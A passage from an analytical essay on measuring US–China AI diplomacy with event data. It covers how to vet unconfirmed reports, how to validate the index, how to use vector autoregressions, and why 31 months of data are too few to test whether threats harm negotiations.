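These views conflict less than they seem to. Control makes it likely that a campaign reflects a decision, but the decision may be to calm the public. The practical question is how much more often campaigns precede hostile acts than restraint. Suppose Beijing retaliates against one American chip rule in five, and that state media campaign before 60% of the retaliations and in 40% of the cases without one. After a campaign, the chance of retaliation is

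(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%.

The state media campaign would raise the estimated chance of retaliation from 20% to only 27%. If state media campaigned in 5% of the cases without retaliation, the estimate would rise to 75%. Researchers need data on the cases without retaliation to calculate either figure.

American officials also speak to audiences at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how defence companies invoked China while seeking a larger military role for AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Friendly language can have domestic motives too. Asia Times (2026) quotes the Chinese columnist Chen Xia, who considered Trump's overture to Beijing a midterm election tactic.

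Each side attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", while Chinese state media claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. A measure based on tone would count both remarks as bad signs for the dialogue, even though it was going ahead.

It therefore helps to keep separate series for domestic and foreign audiences. For China, the domestic series would contain Chinese-language newspapers and television, and the foreign series English editions and statements to other governments. For the United States, the domestic series would contain rallies and social media posts, and the foreign series readouts and speeches abroad. If only the domestic series becomes more hostile, bluster is the more likely explanation. The division is imperfect because Beijing certainly reads Trump's posts, and officials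 know it does.

### The supposed accord of February 2026

One web page reported that the United States and China had reached an accord on AI in February 2026. If true, the accord would be among the most important events in the series, and the dialogue the two countries agreed to in May would be a follow-up.

The later record makes it very doubtful. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the talks planned for September as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) gives the same account. Geopolitechs' history of the talks lists no accord between Lima in 2024 and Beijing in May 2026, and describes Trump's government as "relatively lukewarm" about a dialogue until then. Neither Guo's answer in May nor the AI passages of the September agreement mention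 an earlier deal.

None of this proves that the page is false, because two governments could sign a document without holding a formal dialogue. But a public accord should leave a text on at least one government's website. Until somebody finds that text, the event should be labeled "unconfirmed" and left out of the main series.

A single record like this can badly distort the average for a month with few events. Suppose February had three real events, with weights of +1, −2 and −2, giving a mean of −1.0. Adding a record of a formal agreement at +8.0 raises the mean to +1.25, which changes the month from hostile to friendly.

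Such pages are becoming cheaper to produce. In *Machine-Made Media* (2024), Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric ran detection software on more than 15 million articles from about 3,000 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share of machine-written articles rose by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on sites known for misinformation. Jenna Russell and colleagues later estimated that about 9% of new articles in American newspapers in the summer of 2025 were at least partly machine-written, and found that newspapers rarely disclosed it.

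Detection software makes mistakes, and a machine-written article can be accurate. Neither study measured how much of this material enters GDELT. But GDELT collects online news without checking whether it is true, so a made-up agreement could enter the event table within minutes. POLECAT draws on Factiva, which licenses its sources. That should keep out most fake news sites, but not a newspaper that repeats one of their stories.

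### When to require confirmation

Requiring confirmation from the other government is the best protection against both invented agreements and one-sided claims. In September 2026, confirmation came quickly. The White House posted its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on 25 September, and early reports noted that Beijing had not yet commented. Xinhua published its confirmation at 17:24 the next day, about six hours later if that was Beijing time.

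The May agreement is harder to date. If Bessent's interview counts, both governments had confirmed the dialogue by 19 May, but Washington did not confirm it in a formal text until September. Counting only formal texts would move the agreement four months later, and a researcher looking at what followed it would study the wrong part of the year. The record should keep the date of the first official statement, with the date and form of any confirmation in separate fields.

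The rule should also apply only to claims about what both governments did or agreed. An export restriction is official as soon as one government publishes it, and a threat doesn't need the target's consent. If a period contains ten real agreements and ten real restrictions, but the second government confirms only five of the agreements, dropping the other five would reduce the cooperative share from 50% to 33%. It is safer to calculate the index with and without the unconfirmed agreements.

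A denial needs its own label, because governments have reasons to deny true reports. At the briefing where Guo announced the AI dialogue, a reporter asked about a Financial Times story on what China had said about Vladimir Putin at the summit. Guo called the story "completely false", which establishes Beijing's public position but not what was said at the summit.

Leaks fall between these categories. On 21 July, Reuters reported the September talks, citing five unnamed sources. China's foreign ministry had not commented on the subject since May. Trump confirmed the report two days later. A researcher can record such leaks as unconfirmed, then mark them as confirmed when an official confirms them, keeping the dates of both the leak and the confirmation.

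### Whether governments would game the index

Governments have tried to influence other indices. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank had hired to investigate its *Doing Business* rankings, found that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. The Bank then abandoned the rankings.

No one would have reason to manipulate a US–China AI index unless it mattered to investors or legislators. If it did, the obvious method would be to add friendly words. Schrodt's weights are higher for an appeal for cooperation than for a consultation, so a one-sentence appeal in a speech would improve a government's score more than a round of talks. A ministry could also split one announcement into several, or publish a restriction just after the index's monthly cut-off.

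Some governments might prefer to look more hostile. A leader who wants others to believe a threat, or who faces an election, could welcome a low score.

Groups outside the two countries could also distort the measurements. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated in 2025 that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suspected that the articles were intended for AI systems. A network of that size could overwhelm any index that counts articles.

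Counting each event once removes most of the benefit of flooding the news with repeated reports, and scoring deeds separately from words limits how much friendly statements can improve a government's score. A government can still improve its score for deeds by actually cooperating, for example by loosening an export control.

Keeping the method secret would make manipulation even harder, but it would also prevent others from checking the index. One compromise is to deposit the codebook and the list of sources with an archive before the measurement period begins and release them when it ends. Governments would not know the exact rules in advance, and readers could later confirm that the researcher had not changed them to suit the results.

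## Testing the index, and testing whether threats harm negotiations

A researcher has to test the index before using it to study threats. If the index drops whenever the two governments quarrel about Taiwan, a drop after a threat to an AI project is weak evidence that the threat did harm. The researcher should decide what counts as passing before looking at any scores, because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any series of numbers afterwards.

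### Pass marks for the index

The index should move in the right direction at events whose dates and meaning are already known. A researcher who used the fifteen US–China events to adjust the keyword list can't also use them to test the index, since it would do well on them even if it failed elsewhere. A colleague who hasn't seen the index should list another 20 dated AI events. A pass mark of 15 correct movements is reasonable, because an index that was equally likely to move up or down would reach it only about 2% of the time.

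The index should also put actions in the right order. The US restricted high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, and China banned mineral exports the next day. A weekly series can't show who moved first, so this test needs daily records. Ordering nine out of ten such pairs correctly would be a good result.

News about the AI dialogue can test whether the index counts the same event more than once. In July 2026 Chow reported that the two countries had agreed in May to launch new talks. On 21 September Euronews published *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Five days later Xinhua announced that they had agreed to establish a dialogue, and on 11 November Sputnik reported that they had launched one. A carelessly built dataset would contain four agreements to start the same talks. The index should rise in May and September, when the governments took new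 steps, barely move for the July article, and record only a speech in November.

Next, the index should not respond to news unrelated to AI. Zhu and colleagues' dataset can be used to test this, because it includes 258 dated US–China events from 2021 to 2025, which they took from the policy website China Briefing. On 12 May 2025, for example, the two countries agreed to cut tariffs, and their news collection for the same day has a report on a Senate resolution about Taiwan. Neither should affect an AI index, but the US Commerce Department's warning the next day against using Huawei's AI chips should. A weekly index would combine all three, so the researcher has to check for AI news in the days around each unrelated event.

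To pass, the index's average movement on quiet days, including its margin of error, must stay below a quarter of its average movement at AI events. Checking only for statistically significant movement isn't enough, since a noisy index could show none by accident.

The last test compares the index with expert judgement. For the main comparison, several specialists from both countries could rate each month's AI relations from a file of dated documents, without seeing the index. Tsinghua's monthly scores would be a poor substitute because they cover the whole US-China relationship, and an AI index that matched them perfectly would add nothing.

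The pass mark here depends on how reliable both measures are. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences and not from random error. If ρ is the true correlation between two quantities, the correlation between their recorded scores is

r = ρ × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

This shrinkage is called attenuation. If the index has a reliability of 0.5 and the experts' average rating has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect true correlation would appear as √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. A pass mark of 0.8 would therefore reject a valid index, while 0.5 is demanding but achievable. With 31 months of data, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.73, so a pass would be only moderate evidence that the index is valid.

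To estimate the index's reliability, a researcher can randomly split the sources in half, build an index from each half and correlate the two. If the correlation is h, the full index has a reliability of 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.33 gives a reliability of about 0.5. Articles copied from one wire story must all go into the same half, or their shared mistakes will inflate the correlation.

| Test | Pass mark | Likely fault if the index fails |
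|---|---|---|
| Direction | 15 of 20 new events | Wrong categories or weights |
| Order | 9 of 10 pairs | Wrong dates, or sender and target swapped |
| Repetition | No new agreement recorded for old news | Duplicates |
| Quiet days | Movement below a quarter of that at AI events | Loose issue filter |
| Expert ratings | Correlation of at least 0.5, and higher than with Tsinghua's scores | Missed events, or an index of general relations |

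An index that fails a test may be worth repairing, but the researcher then needs to test it again on new events, because the repairs may fit only the events that exposed the fault.

### How to model two governments' responses

Political scientists often study rivals with a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each government's behaviour from the recent behaviour of both. Let Uₜ be the score for American actions toward China in week t, and Cₜ the score for Chinese actions toward the United States. The simplest version has two equations:

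Uₜ = a₁ + b₁Uₜ₋₁ + c₁Cₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ

Cₜ = a₂ + b₂Cₜ₋₁ + c₂Uₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

The a terms set each government's usual level. The b terms measure inertia, or how much a government repeats what it did last week. The c terms measure its response to the other government, and the e terms are what the equations didn't predict.

If c₂ is positive, China tends to respond to American hostility with hostility and to American cooperation with cooperation. If c₂ is negative, China tends to become friendlier after American pressure, which is roughly what supporters of threats hope for.

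Suppose both b terms are 0.5, both c terms are 0.2, and the United States does something unexpected that lowers its score by 10 points. The table shows how far each country's score is from its usual level over time.

| Week | US toward China | China toward US |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −1.6 |

Economists call this path an impulse response. China's score stays low in week 2 partly because of its own inertia and partly because the United States is still hostile. A researcher couldn't separate these two causes using only the raw scores.

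Researchers say that American behaviour "Granger-causes" Chinese behaviour if it improves predictions of later Chinese behaviour. The term is misleading because one government's behaviour can predict the other's without influencing it. For example, if both governments soften their language before a planned summit, and Washington usually does so a week earlier, American language will predict Chinese language even if nobody in Beijing pays attention to it.

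The equations also need a lot of data. A VAR with k lags has 2k + 1 coefficients in each of its two equations. With 31 months of data, using one lag leaves 30 usable months to estimate three coefficients per equation. Using 14 lags leaves only 17 months for 29 coefficients, which is too few to estimate them.

### What studies of rivals have found

Reciprocity is common between rivals. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) used VARs and three event datasets to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They found that the three powers responded to each other in kind, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". They also traced what followed six cooperative initiatives, including Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear tests in 1985.

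Goldstein and Freeman (1991) described the three powers' behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine in a follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*. Routine matters for AI because an agency that is already preparing a series of chip rules may keep publishing them whatever China does. A test that ignored this would wrongly count the next rule as a response to China.

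But reciprocity alone doesn't bring lasting cooperation. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied VARs to 12 pairs of countries. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict behaved reciprocally, as did most of the others. A lasting improvement seemed to require either reciprocity or a response to American actions, or both, but neither was sufficient, and neither predicted which pairs would cooperate more in the long run. Evidence that China answers American statements in kind would therefore not be enough to predict whether the AI talks will succeed.

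The war in Bosnia is some evidence that coercion can work. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in August and September 1995. The Serbs then withdrew their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, and the Dayton agreement ended the war later that year. But Croatian and Bosnian government troops were also advancing at the time, so the bombing may not have been the only cause. NATO was also far stronger than the Serb forces, and it used force rather than only threatening to. The United States and China can each do the other serious harm, so a threat between them is more likely to bring a counter-threat.

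Early studies often gave no margins of error for their impulse responses. *Advances in Bayesian Time Series Modeling and the Study of Politics* (Brandt and Freeman, 2005) cites Goldstein and Freeman's work on the three powers as an example. Brandt and Freeman reanalysed weekly data on the United States, Israel and the Palestinians from April 1979 to December 1988. After an unexpectedly cooperative Palestinian action, Israel at first became more cooperative, but more hostile within about a month. Standard methods gave such wide margins that Israel seemed not to react. Brandt and Freeman's preferred method, which allows for related errors in neighbouring weeks, made the pattern visible.

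Brandt and Freeman used a Bayesian model, which starts from stated beliefs, called a prior, and revises them using the data. Their prior included the belief that recent weeks matter much more than distant ones. Such beliefs help when data are scarce, but they can also strongly affect the result. Brandt and Freeman asked what would have happened if the United States had stayed unusually cooperative toward Israel for 12 weeks after Yasser Arafat renounced terrorism in December 1988. For the last of those weeks, the model forecast a score of −13 for Israeli actions toward the Palestinians with their prior, and −31 with a prior containing almost no assumptions. They had about 500 weeks of data, while an AI series has about 130, many of them empty. A researcher should therefore publish the results under several priors.

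A two-country model can also leave out important domestic influences, such as public opinion. In *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility*, Brandt, Colaresi and Freeman (2008) added Israeli Jewish opinion about the prospects for peace to a model of the same conflict, and its forecasts improved. When that opinion became more peaceful, Palestinian hostility toward Israelis rose. For AI, the equivalent might be American opinion about the technology's dangers, which could affect what Washington threatens and which agreements it is willing to sign.

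The length of the periods used to group events can distort all of these results. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, used United Nations records of attacks between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, timed to within five minutes. Israel responded to an attack after 40 minutes on average, and 99% of violent episodes lasted less than 30 days. Yet when they added up the attacks by day and fitted a standard VAR, Israel seemed to respond to a single attack for nearly 30 days. They showed mathematically that grouping actions into fixed periods can shrink an estimated response, inflate it or reverse its sign.

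They found that actions lasting several days were a likely cause of the distortion. Chip controls also stretch over time, since an agency files a rule on one day, enforces it from another and decides on licences for months. China's mineral ban presents the opposite problem because it came one day after the American restriction. A monthly series records both in the same month, so the equations above, which use only the previous month, would miss the clearest case of retaliation in the record.

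### A design for testing threats

To test whether threats against AI projects harm negotiations, a researcher has to decide five things in advance. The table gives one reasonable set of choices.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A public statement by one government that it will attack, sabotage or disable the other's AI projects, dated by its first publication |
| Outcome | The target government's statements about the AI talks, and whether the next planned session takes place |
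| Lag | 14 days for statements, 90 days for sessions |
| Comparison periods | Periods without a threat at a similar distance from the next planned meeting |
| Comparison series | The target's statements about another subject under negotiation, such as drug enforcement |

The outcome excludes the threat itself and all chip controls, because otherwise a threat would worsen the score by definition. It also covers only the target's behaviour, because a government that has just made a threat will probably sound hostile for a while, and that doesn't show that the talks have suffered.

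The comparison series helps separate changes specific to AI from changes in the general relationship. Suppose the target's score on the AI talks falls from +2 to −1 after a threat, while its score on drug enforcement falls from +3 to +1. The AI score fell 3 points and the drug score fell 2, so only 1 point of the drop seems specific to AI. This calculation assumes that the threat didn't affect the drug talks. If Beijing cancelled every meeting in protest, both scores would fall equally, and the method would show no effect even though the threat did great damage.

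The Geneva talks, the September 2026 talks and the round promised for November are too few for a statistical test, so the main outcome has to be what officials say about the talks.

### Why the present record can't answer the question

The most basic obstacle to testing whether threats harm negotiations is that the record contains no official threat of sabotage. Reactions to chip rules may not be a good substitute, because a government that tolerates a chip rule might walk out of talks over a threat to its data centres.

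Some threats and talks may also go unreported. A government might make a threat in private so that the other side can give way without embarrassment. Suppose talks stall after 40% of threats and in 20% of periods without one, but a quarter of the periods recorded as free of threats contained a private one. The stall rate in the periods recorded as threat-free would then be 25%, and the apparent effect of threats would shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. Private threats may also work differently from public ones, in which case estimates based on the public record would be wrong for threats in general.

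Governments also choose when to make threats, and may do so because talks are already failing. Suppose talks are in trouble in 50 of 100 fortnights and healthy in the other 50. Suppose also that they stall in half of the troubled fortnights and a fifth of the healthy ones, whether or not a government makes a threat.

| State of the talks | Fortnights with a threat | Of these, stalled | Fortnights without a threat | Of these, stalled |
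|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Healthy | 5 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | 25 | 11 (44%) | 75 | 24 (32%) |

Threats appear to make a stall 12 percentage points more likely, although they have no effect. Comparing troubled fortnights only with other troubled ones removes the error, but this requires knowing how the talks were going before each threat, which governments hide. The bias can also make threats look harmless, if officials take hostile steps only when they think the relationship can withstand them. The US filed its remote-access chip rule three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, perhaps because officials were confident the meeting would go ahead.

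The problem is much easier when the timing is routine, as studies of military exercises in Korea show. The US and South Korea have held joint exercises since 1976, so a researcher can compare North Korea's behaviour around the exercises with its behaviour at other times. *War Games* (D'Orazio, 2012) did this with ICEWS data and found that North Korea did not systematically escalate its words or actions. *DPRK provocations and US-ROK Military Exercises* (Cha, Lee and Lim, 2016) compared exercises with North Korean provocations over twelve years, first in spring and then in autumn as well, which gives roughly 24 dated episodes.

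Even there, the answer depends on the data. *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula* used new records of both the exercises and North Korea's behaviour, and found that North Korea systematically responded with aggression, more so when an exercise posed a greater threat. If researchers can reach opposite conclusions about annual exercises, a single result about AI threats would deserve little confidence. Still, the Korean finding on severity suggests that grouping mild and severe threats together could hide an effect.

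Summits are another difficulty because they affect every subject at once. In September 2026 the officials who held the AI talks also discussed tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to the commerce ministry's account in Global Times. If relations on AI and trade both improve that week, the comparison series can't show whether the AI talks contributed anything. Leaving out summit weeks would solve this but would also remove most of the AI diplomacy.

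### How large an effect 31 months could reveal

Suppose all of these obstacles disappeared and the researcher had a good monthly measure of threats. From May 2024 to November 2026 there are 31 months. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For n independent months, the smallest correlation that meets this standard is about

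r = tanh(2.80/√(n − 3)).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The function tanh converts the result back to the scale of a correlation. With 31 months, r is about 0.48. Threats would then account for 23% of the month-to-month variation in the state of the talks, which is a large share for one influence among many.

Measurement error raises the required correlation further. If the index has a reliability of 0.5, the attenuation formula gives a true correlation of 0.48/√0.5, or about 0.68, so threats would have to account for nearly half of the variation.

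Real months also depend on each other. If relations are bad in October, they will probably be bad in November, so November adds less new information than a separate month would. When each series has a correlation between one month and the next, φ₁ for the first and φ₂ for the second, the number of independent months is roughly

n × (1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂).

If both correlations are 0.5, the 31 months are worth about 19 independent ones.

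| Conditions | Recorded correlation needed | True correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent months, no measurement error | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Index reliability of 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| The same, with a reliability of 0.8 for the measure of threats | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Index reliability of 0.5, with dependent months | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| All of these problems together | 0.61 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the test could detect an effect only if threats determined almost everything about the talks. A result of "no significant effect" would therefore not show whether threats harm negotiations.

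Weekly data don't solve the problem. The period has about 131 weeks, but neighbouring weeks are more alike than neighbouring months. If each series has a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, 131 weeks carry about as much information as 29 independent weeks. A week also contains fewer events than a month, so its score is less reliable.

Better measurement helps more, by reducing the number of months of data needed. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3. A researcher would need about 172 independent months, or more than 14 years, with a reliability of 0.5, but about 107 months, or 9 years, with a reliability of 0.8. A few weeks of hand-checking records could therefore shorten the wait by about five years, although 9 years is still too long for anyone deciding now whether to threaten a data centre.

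All these figures assume that threats vary fairly smoothly from month to month. If only three months contained a threat, the result would depend almost entirely on what else happened in those three months.

### What researchers can do now

The simplest use of the index is to monitor the relationship without claiming to explain it. A monthly report could give separate figures for each government's words and deeds toward the other, with margins of error and the number of events. It could also list each promised session and whether it took place. Negotiators could then notice, for example, that friendly statements had continued for three months while both governments missed every date they had set.

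The next step is to use daily data to compare the target's statements in the 14 days after each threat with those in the 14 days before, then repeat the calculation for thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. If the real dates show a larger drop than 95% of the random sets, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Short windows reduce the risk that some other change caused the drop, but they can't rule out that failing talks prompted the threats.

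Even this design needs more threats than the record contains. Suppose talks stall in 20% of ordinary windows and after 40% of threats. With ten threats, the researcher would need to see at least five stalls to rule out chance, and would see that many only 37% of the time. Ten threats could never show that threats help, because even if threats had no effect, there would be an 11% chance that no talks stalled after any of them.

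Using chip controls as a substitute leaves even less data. The table of US–China events has four hostile American deeds. Two, in December 2024 and April 2025, came before the governments had agreed on a continuing dialogue, so there were no regular talks to harm. The other two came eight days apart in November 2026. Their windows overlap, and the first window also includes the Shenzhen meeting, so a researcher can describe what happened that month but can't calculate a meaningful average from it.

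The index is therefore most useful for choosing which episodes to read closely. These should include every threat or restriction that meets the written definition, whether or not the talks suffered, and some ordinary weeks picked at random. For each one, the researcher can look for evidence that doesn't show up in an average, such as whether officials postponed a scheduled meeting, whether they gave the threat as the reason, and whether they had been complaining about something else the week before. If Beijing had started to delay a session before a threat, the threat can't have caused the first delay, even if the dates seem to fit in a monthly chart.

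The list should also include weeks that a forecasting model gets badly wrong. In *When Forecasts Fail*, Kurzman and Hasnain (2014) used relations between Israelis and Palestinians to argue that forecasts may be most likely to fail at the dramatic turning points that people most want to predict. They distinguished four kinds of shock. The size of a response can change, as when a chip rule that would once have led to a complaint leads to a cancelled meeting. The causes can change, as they would with a first official threat of sabotage. A response can last longer than before, or a new actor can enter, such as a third country that joins the talks. Neither government has officially threatened sabotage in the months since Geneva, so a model fitted to those months would have to forecast the weeks after a first threat from behaviour that preceded it.
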